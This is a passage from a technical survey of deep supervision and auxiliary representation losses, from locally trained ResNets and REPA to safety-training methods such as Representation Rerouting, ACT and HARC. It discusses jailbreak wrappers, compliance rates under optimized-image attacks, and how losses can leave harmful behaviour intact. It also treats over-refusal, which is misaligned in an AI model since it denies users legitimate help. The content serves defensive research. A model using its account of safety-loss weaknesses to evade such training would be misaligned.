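The idea that an early classifier destroys information was a conjecture in 2017. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, tested it in an extreme setting. They cut a 32-layer ResNet into K modules, gave each its own classifier, and blocked the gradient between modules, so that no module received any signal from the layers above it. The test error on CIFAR-10 rose steeply with K:

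| Modules | 1 (ordinary training) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 7.37% | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |

They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on each layer. In the early layers, the features from local training separated the classes much better than those from ordinary training. But the later locally trained modules improved the separation only slightly, while the ordinary network kept improving through its last layer and ended up ahead.

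To find out why, they estimated how much information each layer's activations retained about the image and about the correct class. They measured the first by training a decoder to reconstruct the image, and the second by training a new, more powerful network on the activations. In the ordinary network, information about the class stayed constant from layer to layer while information about the image declined. With local training, both dropped in the first few modules. An early module is too small to use every clue in the image, so it keeps those that help its own classifier and discards others that a deeper network could have used. Later layers can't recover the discarded clues because their only input comes from the layers below.

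If this explanation is right, forcing each module to preserve information should help, and it does. The replacement loss for a module with activations h, image x and label y is

L = −λ₁ · I(h, x) − λ₂ · I(h, y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In practice the first term becomes a reconstruction loss and the second a classification or contrastive loss. With both terms, local training came close to ordinary training while using less than 40% of the memory. Performance fell sharply as λ₁ approached zero. This intervention is better evidence than the estimates alone, since a trained decoder measures information only roughly.

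Local losses other than classification also have this weakness. *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024) compares ordinary training with several layer-wise methods, including two that train each layer to group images of the same class, and confirms a performance gap.

For deep supervision, the 7% that Huang and colleagues measured is more relevant than the 24.59% error, because the output loss still reaches every layer and can discourage it from discarding useful information. But the result from the linear classifiers is a warning for both methods, because the early layers became better at separating the classes while the network as a whole became worse at classifying.

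### Class labels and teacher hints on the same network

The thin 19-layer student of Romero and colleagues reached 91.61% on CIFAR-10 with hints but only 88.2% with a label loss at every layer. Romero and colleagues suggest that labels may be "too aggressive" a target for a middle layer, and their setup makes this plausible. The student's eleventh layer had to match the second layer of a five-layer teacher, so the student had eleven layers to produce what the teacher produced in two, and eight more to turn the result into a class. A label loss at the eleventh layer instead trains the network to predict the class without those last eight layers.

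They also tried training with class labels in two stages, first on the lower half of the student and then on the whole network. The second stage failed to learn, with or without the teacher's soft probabilities. So pre-training the lower half isn't enough by itself, and what it learns also matters.

The difference of 3.4 points still overstates the advantage of hints, because the student trained with hints also learned from the teacher's soft probabilities in its second stage, while the one with deep supervision learned only from labels. Deep supervision can also do much better on a network that suits it. Lee and colleagues' design reached 91.78% on the same images, slightly above the student with hints. The experiment shows that labels at every layer are a poor way to train a very thin, deep network from tiny random weights, but it is weaker evidence about networks that already train well.

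### Easier labels for earlier layers

Intermediate classifiers can be trained on different labels from the final classifier. In *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts*, Li, Zia and colleagues (2018) object that using the same label everywhere assumes that the best features for an early classifier are also the best building blocks for a late one. They instead train earlier layers on coarser labels that the final label must imply, as "truck" implies "vehicle". On CIFAR-100, training middle layers on broad categories improved recognition of the narrow ones.

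The paper illustrates the benefit with a network of two units, each followed by a ReLU. Suppose the true rule is h = ReLU(3x − 2) and y = ReLU(h − 7), and the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. All three outputs are 0. The wrong rule h = ReLU(x − 1), y = ReLU(3h − 10) also gives 0 for all three, so a loss on the output can't distinguish the two rules. At x = 4, the true rule gives 3 and the wrong one gives 0. On the training inputs, the hidden values are 1, 4 and 7 under the true rule, and 0, 1 and 2 under the wrong one. (The paper prints 0, 0 and 1 as the correct hidden values, which don't follow from its own weights, but this doesn't affect the argument.) If the right values of h are known, a loss on h would therefore rule out the wrong rule without any new inputs.

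Coarser labels are still used. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a retrospective by Lee and colleagues on their method, cites YOLOv7, a 2023 object detector whose side classifiers learn from coarse-to-fine labels derived from the final classifier's predictions. The retrospective presents YOLOv7 as a case where deep supervision still helps a network that converges well without it. Its other examples include networks that find edges in photographs or outline organs in medical scans. The output in these tasks is an image, so middle layers can reasonably predict a rougher version of it. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022) notes, however, that the features of shallow layers are generic and limited in what they can represent, which makes these layers a poor place for a demanding label.

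### Supervision at every pass of a recursive model

A different form of deep supervision has recently appeared in small networks that solve puzzles by running the same layers repeatedly. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of 2025 produces an answer after each full pass, a loss is applied to that answer, and the next pass starts from the resulting hidden state. The gradient does not flow back from one pass to the previous one. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. A plain transformer of similar size did almost as well as HRM's two-level design, but the repeated passes made a large difference, especially during training. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then replaced the two levels with a single, smaller network and kept the loss at every pass.

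These models block the gradient between passes, as local training did between parts of the ResNet, where it failed badly. But the passes share all their weights, so each loss trains the whole network and no part of it serves only an early classifier. Early and late passes also have the same task, improving the current answer, so the label is not premature, unlike at layer 4 of 8. The model also receives the puzzle again at each pass and can recover whatever the hidden state has dropped, much as a DenseNet can. The success of these models is therefore evidence for repeated refinement with feedback, but it gives little reason to expect a label loss at layer 16 of an ordinary language model to help.

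### A harmful-or-harmless label

A safety loss that makes a middle layer separate harmful from harmless prompts is deep supervision with two classes. In its simplest form, with y = 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text, it is

L = L_output + λ · H(y, p), where p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The sigmoid turns a score into a probability, and w and b are the weights and bias of a linear classifier. The gradient with respect to the hidden state is (p − y) · w, so the loss pushes each hidden state only along w, whereas a hint loss pulls on every coordinate. A two-class loss is therefore less likely to directly overwrite other information at that layer, although the changes to the network's weights that shift the hidden state can have side effects.

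If the classifier already gives a harmful prompt a probability of 0.99, the gradient is only −0.01 · w, so the loss barely changes the hidden state. Chat models often represent harm before any such training, as the harmfulness directions in HARC indicate. A classifier trained along with the model can also reach a low loss mostly through changes to its own weights. Deep supervision could change more in 2014, when the early layers started from random weights.

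HARC, from 2026, is the closest published match among the safety losses described earlier. In effect, it uses two linear classifiers whose directions come from average activations instead of gradient training. One of them concerns refusal. This addresses a gap in the simple version, where a layer can separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly while the layers above ignore the distinction. The ResNet experiments show this is a real possibility, since better separation in early layers went with worse final answers.

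Chua and colleagues found that HARC caused less over-refusal than ordinary fine-tuning, so a two-class loss on hidden states doesn't have to make a model overcautious. HARC's KL term on harmless answers may explain much of this result. Like the reconstruction term in local training, it penalizes the model for losing information that the original model used.

Two classes may still be too few for some requests. By the standard of Li, Zia and colleagues, an intermediate label should follow from the desired answer, as "harmful" does when the desired answer is a refusal. But the desired answer to a question about how a poison affects the body may be an explanation that leaves out how to obtain or use it. Neither label follows from that answer, yet the loss has to push the hidden state toward one of them. If the trainer labels such questions harmful, the model will probably over-refuse, and a test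 with only clearly harmless prompts would not detect this.

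## Auxiliary representation losses, their weight and their timing

An intermediate label helps most when the final answer depends on it. Training on such a label means adding an auxiliary loss, which is used to shape training and isn't a goal in itself. The trainer has to choose how heavily to weight this loss and when to remove it, because a loss that speeds up early training can hinder later training.

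### Extra labels for a two-step task

*Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016; first submitted in 2013) introduces an image classification task with an unlabeled first step. Each image has 64 × 64 black or white pixels, divided into an 8 × 8 grid of blocks. Three blocks each contain a shape of one of ten kinds, randomly rotated and drawn in one of two sizes. The label is 1 if all three shapes are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. A network has to recognize the shapes before it can compare them, but the label gives only the result of the comparison.

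The lower part of their network processes each block separately and outputs 11 numbers, one for each kind of shape and one for an empty block. The upper part takes all 64 × 11 numbers and predicts the final label. In one version, Gülçehre and Bengio first trained the lower part to classify the contents of every block, then trained the upper part on the final label. In the other, they trained both parts together on the final label alone. They call the block labels "hints", but these come from the task's designer, whereas a FitNets hint comes from a teacher network. The table gives the error on test images, where guessing would give 50%.

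| Training images | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final label only | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| With labels for each block | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

Many standard methods, including decision trees and an ordinary convolutional network, did no better than guessing at any of these sizes. The two-part design therefore helped by itself. With a larger network and extensive tuning, the version without extra labels reached 6.7% on 80,000 images. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, later solved the task with 100% accuracy using a generic model. So the extra labels made the task much easier, but a network can learn it without them.

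Without the extra labels, the network in the table reached a training error of zero at every size because it had memorized its training images. Memorization was not the only problem, since a similar network still had a test error of 27.5% when Gülçehre and Bengio gave it a stream of more than a million new images, which should have prevented memorization. They concluded that the extra labels help with both optimization and regularization. In a control experiment, they supplied the kind of each shape directly as input, and a small network learned the comparison perfectly within a few passes through the data. The hard part was evidently discovering the shapes from a label that only indicates whether they match. The extra labels also contain much more information, with 64 answers per image instead of one, which probably accounts for some of the benefit.

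The extra labels didn't have to stay in use. Gülçehre and Bengio trained one network with them for a single pass through 40,000 images and then on the final label alone. Its test error was 39% after the first pass and 0% by the 18th pass without them. In another experiment, they combined the two losses from the start:

L = λ · L_blocks + (1 − λ) · L_label

Lowering the auxiliary loss weight λ from 1 to 0.1 over 10,000 steps made the network learn the shapes first and the comparison later. FitNets follows the same order but switches abruptly between its two stages.

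### Aligning a diffusion model with an image encoder

The best-documented recent auxiliary loss of this kind is representation alignment (REPA), which Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, developed for diffusion models. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In the version they mostly used, training mixes an image x with random noise ε,

x_t = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

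and the network v learns to predict the direction from the image to the noise:

L_denoise = mean of ‖v(x_t, t) − (ε − x)‖²

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows its own predictions back to t = 0 in small steps.

Yu and colleagues argue that training is slow mainly because the model has to learn good internal features, and denoising is an inefficient way to learn them. Even after 7 million steps, a diffusion transformer's hidden states were much worse for classifying images than those of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. So they used DINOv2 as a teacher:

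L_REPA = −mean over n of cos(y_n, g(h_n))

L = L_denoise + λ · L_REPA

Here y_n is DINOv2's vector for patch n of the clean image, h_n is the diffusion model's hidden state for the same patch of the noisy image, usually taken at layer 8, and g is a small trained projector. The hidden state has to predict what the clean image contains, although the model receives only the noisy one.

They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with real ones; a lower score is better. Their largest model, with 675 million weights and 28 layers, had an FID of 17.2 after 400,000 steps of ordinary training and 8.3 after 7 million. With REPA, it reached 7.9 after 400,000 steps, which is the basis for the reported speed-up of more than 17.5 times. This figure counts only the diffusion model's training steps, not the compute used to train DINOv2.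 The gain in final quality was smaller. When guidance, a technique that improves images during generation, was used both with and without REPA, REPA lowered the FID from 2.06 to 1.80. Limiting the guidance to part of the generation process lowered REPA's FID further, to 1.42.

The choice of teacher mattered more than the loss weight, λ. A model with 458 million parameters had an FID of 18.8 without alignment, 12.5 with the weakest teacher encoder tested and 9.7 with the best. For the largest model, the FID was 8.6 at λ = 0.25, 7.9 at 0.5, and 7.8 at both 0.75 and 1. λ probably had less effect because the alignment loss uses a cosine, which always lies between −1 and 1, so it can't grow out of proportion to the denoising loss.

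### Ending the alignment part-way

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, tested how long the alignment should last. When they removed the loss after 400,000 steps, the model went on to produce better images than one that kept it. When they removed it after 100,000 steps, the model did worse. They then built a method called HASTE, which adds a second alignment loss on attention weights and drops both losses at a set step. These are the FIDs for the largest model:

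| Alignment loss | After 200,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 14.8 |
| Features only (REPA) | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Attention only | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| Both | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| Both, removed after 250,000 steps | 9.9 | 5.3 |

Using both losses gave the best result at 200,000 steps, but by 500,000 steps it was worse than using REPA alone unless the losses had been turned off.

The size of the benefit is uncertain, however. At 400,000 steps, the model that kept both losses had an FID of 5.5, better than the 7.3 of the model that had dropped them. By 500,000 steps, the model that kept them had worsened to 8.1, while the one that dropped them had improved to 5.3. A change this large suggests unstable training, and Wang and colleagues observed oscillations after 250,000 steps, so comparing the models at a single step is risky. Results for two smaller models also favor ending the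 losses early. At 400,000 steps, doing so had improved the FID from 21.3 to 19.6 in one and from 8.9 to 7.9 in the other.

Keeping the alignment loss on doesn't stop progress altogether. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the largest model's FID kept falling, from 7.9 at 400,000 steps to 6.4 at 1 million and 5.9 at 4 million. With guidance, REPA and HASTE both reached a best FID of 1.42, but REPA took 4 million steps and HASTE took 2.5 million, so HASTE saved training time without improving the final quality.

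Wang and colleagues attribute the late harm to a mismatch between the two networks' tasks. DINOv2 learned to recognize what is in an image, so it can discard fine texture, but a diffusion model has to generate that texture. Early in training, the diffusion model doesn't yet represent even the rough objects and layout, and DINOv2's features supply them. Later it needs details that those features don't contain, and the alignment loss pulls its hidden states away from them. To support this explanation, they blurred the images they gave to DINOv2, leaving only coarse structure. The early benefit was almost the same, which shows that it doesn't depend on fine detail, but this result doesn't establish that missing detail causes the late harm.

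Researchers found the reverse timing for GoogLeNet's side classifiers, which made no difference early in training and helped slightly near the end. Auxiliary losses evidently don't share a single best schedule. The benefit should come early if the target contains something the network would take a long time to learn, but it may come late if the loss works mainly as a regularizer.

### Paired texts in language models

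LLM-JEPA, a 2025 method named after the "joint-embedding predictive architecture" of earlier image models, adds a similar auxiliary loss to language model training. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes the method as treating a written description and the matching code as two views of the same content. It trains the model to predict its embedding of one view from its embedding of the other. The model could make this prediction trivial by giving every input nearly the same vector, so the method includes a safeguard against such collapse.

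According to the survey, LLM-JEPA outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. The tests included GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Spider (turning questions into database queries). The main limitation is that the method needs naturally paired data, and most text doesn't come in pairs.

Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) point out in *ER-JEPA* that a good match between embeddings doesn't ensure good answers. Their method stores training pairs in a memory and retrieves relevant ones at each step, and they report that it consistently outperforms LLM-JEPA on four datasets. But the retrieved pairs add training on both the embedding loss and the output loss, so the improvement may come partly from the extra training on the output loss.

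Like LLM-JEPA, ACT compares a model's hidden states on two versions of the same content. Its pairs are easier to obtain because a trainer can wrap any plain prompt. Closely matching hidden states is also a more natural goal for ACT, because the wrapped and plain prompts should lead to the same answer, whereas LLM-JEPA pairs a description with its code, which the model must still tell apart.

### Comparing the gradients

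To find out whether an auxiliary loss is helping, a trainer can compare its gradient with that of the main loss. Let g_main and g_aux be the two gradients with respect to the weights that both losses train, η the step size and λ the weight of the auxiliary loss. For a small step, the main loss changes by about

−η · (‖g_main‖² + λ · g_main · g_aux)

The first term in the brackets is the progress from the main loss alone. The second term has the same sign as the cosine between the gradients, so the auxiliary loss adds to this progress when the cosine is positive and reduces it when the cosine is negative.

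Suppose a model has only two weights, g_main is (2, 1), η is 0.1 and λ is 1:

| Auxiliary gradient | Cosine with (2, 1) | Sum of gradients | Change in main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (2, 1) | −0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 0.8 | (3, 3) | −0.9 |
| (−2, 1) | −0.6 | (0, 2) | −0.2 |

Suppose the main loss has gradient (2, 1), the step size is 0.1 and the auxiliary weight λ is 1. To first order, a step along the main gradient alone lowers the main loss by 0.5. Adding the auxiliary gradient (1, 2), which agrees with the main one, lowers it by 0.9. Adding (−2, 1), which conflicts with the main gradient, still lowers the main loss, but only by 0.2. If λ is 2, the sum with the conflicting gradient becomes (−2, 3) and the main loss rises by 0.1. When the gradients conflict, the weight therefore determines whether the main loss falls more slowly or rises.

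Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, turned this comparison into a training rule. In its simpler form, each step adds the auxiliary gradient to the main gradient only if their cosine is zero or more. A second form multiplies the auxiliary gradient by max(0, cosine). They mostly used the simpler form because small batches give noisy estimates of the cosine, and its sign is easier to estimate than its exact value.

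In a model with a single weight θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ², the auxiliary loss can first help training and then hinder it. If training starts at θ = −20, both losses push θ upwards until it reaches 0. From there to 10, the auxiliary loss pulls it back. If training minimizes (θ − 10)² + λθ² throughout, it ends at θ = 10/(1 + λ), which is 5 for λ = 1 and about 9.1 for λ = 0.1. Lowering λ reduces the error, but θ reaches 10 only if the auxiliary loss is removed. Wang and colleagues describe this form of conflict in REPA.

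Du and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, their rule leads to a local minimum of the main loss. They could not guarantee that it gets there faster than training on the main loss alone, and in one of their constructed examples it was slower. They also tested it on pairs of ImageNet classes, with one class as the main task and the other as the auxiliary task. Similar classes, such as Siberian husky and malamute, gave higher cosines than dissimilar ones, such as traffic light and rock python. The cosines for dissimilar pairs were mostly negative, and training on these pairs with a fixed weight lowered accuracy on the main task. The rule restored accuracy to the level of training on the main task alone, but only after about 15,000 steps. *Adaptive Transfer Learning on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) replaces this on/off rule with a small model that learns to weight each auxiliary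 loss using the cosine and other signals.

Wang and colleagues measured the same cosine for REPA, using the weights of the diffusion model's eighth block. They expected conflict mainly at low noise levels, where the model fills in fine detail. The table averages their results over five such levels, from t = 0.02 to t = 0.10.

| Training steps | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 | 4 million |
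|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.28 |

They describe a shift from agreement to conflict after about 400,000 steps, but only the measurement at 4 million steps shows a clear conflict. From 100,000 to 600,000 steps, the gradients were almost at right angles and switched back and forth between agreement and conflict at individual noise levels. The results fit their explanation of the harm late in training but don't identify the best moment to stop.

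The cosine was also close to zero early on, when REPA was greatly speeding up training. It measures only a step's immediate effect, so it can miss the benefit of features that become useful thousands of steps later. Du and colleagues similarly warn that a negative cosine at one step doesn't prove that the auxiliary loss slows training overall. Ending the loss at several points and comparing the finished models takes more compute but is more reliable.

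### Weights and schedules in RR and ACT

Representation Rerouting also changes its weights during training, through the coefficients c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T. With α = 10, they are:

| | Start (t = 0) | Middle (t = T/2) | End (t = T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting, c_s | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Retain, c_r | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

The weight on rerouting falls by half over the run, but rerouting still gets three times as much total weight as retaining. Zou and colleagues call this an example schedule, so the method doesn't depend on these exact values.

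Rerouting can still stop in practice, because its loss has no gradient once the activation is at a right angle to the original, whatever the value of c_s. The loss becomes active again if later steps turn the activation back towards its original direction. Late in training, the rerouting loss therefore serves to counter such reversals, whereas the REPA loss keeps increasing alignment until the match is perfect.

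ACT's weight is constant but very small. Irpan and colleagues used 0.0001, compared with 1 for BCT, because activation gradients have a strong effect. Part of the difference comes from the losses' different units. If each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state differs from its target by 0.5, the squared distance is 1,024. Multiplying by 0.0001 gives about 0.10, similar to the cross-entropy of a token the model predicts with probability 0.90.

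ACT and BCT are separate training methods, so their weights don't balance two terms in one objective. When a model trains on only one loss, multiplying that loss by 0.0001 has the same effect in plain gradient descent as making the learning rate 10,000 times smaller. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of the effect of a constant factor. The weight of 0.0001 therefore doesn't measure how strongly ACT changes a model, and it may not suit training that combines ACT with an output loss. Irpan and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each method, so their comparison is fairer than it looks from the two weights.

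### Whether a safety loss should end early

Neither RR nor ACT shows whether ending a hidden-state safety loss partway through training would help, since RR's rerouting weight never reaches zero and ACT's weight is fixed. The REPA results are a reason to test this, but when REPA's alignment loss ends, the denoising loss still covers the model's entire task. RR has no such output loss. If rerouting ended early, only the retain loss would remain, and it applies only to harmless text, so later training steps could undo some of the protection.

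Gradient comparison is also harder to apply to RR. Du and colleagues designed their rule for cases where only the main loss matters, but a trainer using RR cares about both harmful and harmless text. The retain loss is meant to resist the side effects of rerouting, so some conflict between the gradients of the retain and rerouting losses is expected and isn't a reason to drop either loss. At the first step, there is nothing to compare, because the activations on harmless text haven't changed yet.

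A simple experiment would be to replace 2T with T in both of RR's coefficients, so that rerouting fades to zero by the last step. The trainer could compare this model with one trained on the original schedule for the same number of steps, measuring attack success, refusals of harmless requests and general ability. An experiment with HARC could follow REPA more closely because HARC already includes output losses, so a trainer could remove the hidden-state terms halfway through and continue with the losses on refusals and harmless answers.

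Wang and colleagues' explanation gives a more specific reason to try this with ACT. The activations on the plain prompt may lack information that the model needs for the wrapped one, just as DINOv2's features lack texture. If a wrapper contains both a jailbreak and an ordinary instruction, such as a request to answer in French, matching the plain prompt too closely could make the model ignore both. A short period of ACT followed by BCT might remove the jailbreak's influence and still let the model use the rest of the wrapper. The model's answers to the plain prompt don't follow the ordinary instruction, so BCT would need answers that do.

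## Layer choice and the path of the gradient

The layer where a hidden-state loss is applied determines which parameters it can change, while its weight and schedule determine how strongly and for how long it acts. In the older experiments, trainers mostly chose layers by rules of thumb, such as FitNets' preference for the middle of the network. A poor choice can do harm, as it did when researchers attached classifiers to early layers of a ResNet.

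### The weights a loss can reach

The hidden state h₁₀ after layer 10 depends on the token embeddings and on the weights of layers 1 to 10. Changing a weight in layer 11 leaves h₁₀ exactly as it was. For any loss L that depends only on h₁₀, the gradient is therefore

∂L/∂W_k = 0 for every layer k > 10

In a model with 32 layers, such a loss can train only the first ten, while an output loss can train all of them.

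Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one matrix per layer. A transformer layer adds its result to the residual stream, so this matrix is I + J_k, where J_k is the derivative of what layer k adds. The identity matrix I passes a copy of the gradient down unchanged. Early layers of a transformer are therefore much less likely to receive too little gradient than those of the image networks of 2014, so shortening their path to the loss is a weaker reason to use a hidden-state loss.

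Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers. Counting from 0, they added LoRA weights to every linear map in layers 0 to 20. If each activation comes from the end of its layer, the gradients reach these weights:

| Weights in layers | Loss at layer 10 | Loss at layer 20 | Output loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
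| 11–20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 21–31 | No | No | Yes |

The last 11 layers keep their original weights, so their activations change only because their inputs do. Copying the original model's layer-20 activations into the RR model at every token would reproduce the original output exactly. RR therefore leaves intact whatever these layers contribute to a harmful answer, and works by changing the inputs that contribution depends on.

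The gradient's reach only limits what training can change. Zou and colleagues supplied the first words of a harmful answer and compared the activations of Llama-3-8B with and without RR. The activations were still much alike at layer 5 but diverged sharply from layer 10 on, before the model had generated a word. Zou and colleagues had expected this because the loss applies at layers 10 and 20. But the gradient from layer 10 also reaches layers 0 to 5, so training could have changed those too. On this prompt, most of the change evidently arose between layers 5 and 10.

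Training a few layers can be enough to stop a model from complying with most harmful requests. For LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which accepts images as well as text, Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layer 16 and trained LoRA weights only in layers 14 to 16. The share of harmful requests the model complied with fell from 77.4% to 2.3%, and from 91.0% to 14.3% when the attacker had optimized the image. Its score on MMMU, a test of understanding images and text together, fell only from 34.7 to 34.2.

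ACT has a loss at every layer, so the number of loss terms that contribute to a weight's gradient depends on its layer. In a 32-layer model, 32 terms contribute to the gradient in layer 1, but only one does in layer 32. These contributions can add up or partly cancel, so early layers don't necessarily change most. Irpan and colleagues froze every MLP to save memory and trained only the attention blocks, so the gradient passed through the MLPs without changing them.

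A trainer can also combine a loss at one layer with an output loss that reaches the rest. *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation* (Chang, Wang and Ma, 2026) did this with models that describe medical scans, using an image encoder trained on medical pictures as the teacher. One loss matched the similarities between image patches in the hidden states entering a chosen layer, and another matched that layer's attention to the patches. Both can train the layers below. In the chosen layer, the attention loss reaches the query and key weights, which determine where attention goes, but not the value weights or the MLP. The ordinary loss on the output text covers everything else, including all the later layers, which can then adapt to the changed activations, as they cannot with RR or RMU.

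### Equal distances with unequal effects

When a loss is applied at layer 10, the 22 layers above it determine how a change there affects the output, but a plain distance between activations does not account for those layers.

Suppose those layers amounted to a single linear readout with weights (10, 0.1), and the result were the logit for complying with a request. At the target activation the logit is 0, so the probability of complying is 0.50. Two students each miss the target by 0.1, in different coordinates:

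| Error | Squared length | Logit | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5025 |

A squared-distance loss penalizes the two errors equally, although the first changes behaviour a lot and the second hardly changes it. An error in the second coordinate would have to be 10, with a squared length of 100, to raise the probability to 0.73. The loss would then be 10,000 times as large for the same change in behaviour.

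In general, let z be the output logits and J the Jacobian of the later layers, the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the hidden state h. A small error δ in h changes the logits by about Jδ. The squared size of this change is

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ

while the loss measures

‖δ‖² = δᵀδ

The two agree, up to a constant factor, only if the later layers respond equally strongly to every direction. For the output probabilities p, the KL divergence caused by the error is about

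½ δᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jδ

The matrix in the middle gives little weight to changes in the logits of tokens that have almost no probability. Since J and p differ across inputs, no fixed reweighting of the coordinates would be right for every input. These formulas also hold only for small errors, but a loss such as RR makes large changes.

The gradient of an output loss includes the Jacobian J of the later layers. If q is the model's probabilities and y the target, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to h is Jᵀ(q − y), which has no component along directions the later layers ignore. The gradient of a squared distance ‖δ‖² is 2δ, regardless of what those layers do.

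Information from the prompt reaches the answer's tokens only through the attention blocks, and each block takes its input from the layer below. The last layer's output at a prompt token therefore has no effect on the answer, except at the final prompt token, where it predicts the answer's first word. ACT still penalizes differences in that output at every shared prompt token as heavily as differences in any other layer.

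Normalization causes a milder mismatch. Most current language models rescale the activation vector to a standard size before each block processes it. Lengthening an activation from (3, 4) to (6, 8) therefore leaves the next block's input unchanged, even though the squared distance is 25. Turning it to (4, 3) moves it a squared distance of only 2 but does change the input. Length still matters, because whatever the block adds counts for less in a longer vector, but squared distance exaggerates its importance.

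Dhakal and colleagues raise the same objection to squared distances. Their method, DistillLens, in effect replaces the Jacobian of all later layers with the output matrix alone, so it can still give too little weight to a direction that affects the output only after a later layer processes it.

Irpan and colleagues found such a mismatch when they tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. Under BCT, the activations on wrapped and plain prompts moved further apart. ACT brought them closer but hardly lowered the cross-entropy on the answers that BCT uses as targets. Both methods reduced sycophancy, so a model can become more consistent in its answers even as its activations on the two kinds of prompt diverge.

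### The flat start of Representation Rerouting

The gradient can also vanish at the very layer where the trainer puts the loss. For RR's cosine, the gradient with respect to the trained activation h is

∇cos(h⁰, h) = (1/‖h‖) · (h⁰/‖h⁰‖ − cos(h⁰, h) · h/‖h‖)

LoRA usually starts with one of its two small matrices set to zero, so the model initially computes exactly what the original does. Then h = h⁰, the cosine is 1, and the two terms in the bracket cancel. The gradient with respect to h is therefore zero, and because backpropagation only multiplies it by other numbers, the gradient for every weight is zero too.

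The retain loss doesn't provide an initial gradient either, because it is an unsquared distance that starts at zero. Its derivative is undefined there, and software normally sets it to zero. In exact arithmetic, RR would therefore never take a first step, even though its loss starts at its highest possible value.

This starting point is a peak of the loss, so any small disturbance is enough to leave it. If h has turned by an angle θ, the gradient has length sin θ / ‖h‖. For an activation of length 5, this gives:

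| Angle from the original | Loss | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 1° | 0.9998 | 0.003 |
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.035 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.141 |
| 89° | 0.017 | 0.200 |

The gradient grows as the activation turns away and drops to zero once it passes a right angle, where the ReLU takes effect.

RR works in practice, so something must cause the first turn, but the published algorithm doesn't specify what. Dropout inside the LoRA additions can't be the cause, because the matrix of zeros cancels its effect. Dropout elsewhere in the network could be, if it is switched on. Rounding could also be the cause, because 16-bit arithmetic can leave a small remainder where the two terms in the bracket should cancel exactly. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the gradients, can turn even a tiny remainder into a first step of normal size.

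If rounding is the cause, the direction in which an activation first turns is partly random, and the loss then amplifies that turn. Two runs with different random seeds might therefore turn the activations for the same harmful text in different directions. A trainer could test this by comparing the final activations across seeds, or could avoid the problem by starting from small random LoRA weights instead of an exact copy.

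RMU and ACT don't have this difficulty. RMU's target is a random vector far from the original activation, and ACT's wrapped activations already differ from the plain ones before training, so both losses have a gradient at the first step. The gradient starts at zero only when a loss measures nothing except how far the model has moved from its starting point.

### Matching layers in the wrong order

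A student with fewer layers than its teacher needs a rule for pairing its layers with the teacher's. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, tested how much the rule matters, partly by using rules that make no sense. (This is a different team from the one behind REPA.)

They compared four rules:

- Forward matching pairs the student's layers, in order, with evenly spaced teacher layers.
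- Reverse matching pairs the student's lower layers with the teacher's upper ones.
- All-to-one matching pairs every student layer with the teacher's middle layer.
- Random matching shuffles the teacher layers used in forward matching, with results averaged over five seeds.

Under each rule, the student trained on a hidden-state loss plus the KL divergence between its outputs and the teacher's. Another student trained on the KL divergence alone. The teachers had 12 layers, except on the two text-generation tasks, where they had 12 in the encoder and 12 in the decoder. The students had three layers for every 12 in the teacher and started from either random weights or weights copied from the teacher.

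The first four columns of scores give accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The last two give BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, for turning data into sentences (DART) and translating English into Romanian (WMT16).

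| Starting weights | Matching | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 | DART | WMT16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | 84.5 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 48.80 | 25.90 |
| Random | None | 63.2 | 81.5 | 61.2 | 81.1 | 38.76 | 8.02 |
| Random | Forward | 72.5 | 83.9 | 64.7 | 85.1 | 32.64 | 18.13 |
| Random | Reverse | 69.3 | 84.3 | 65.2 | 83.3 | 33.12 | 17.15 |
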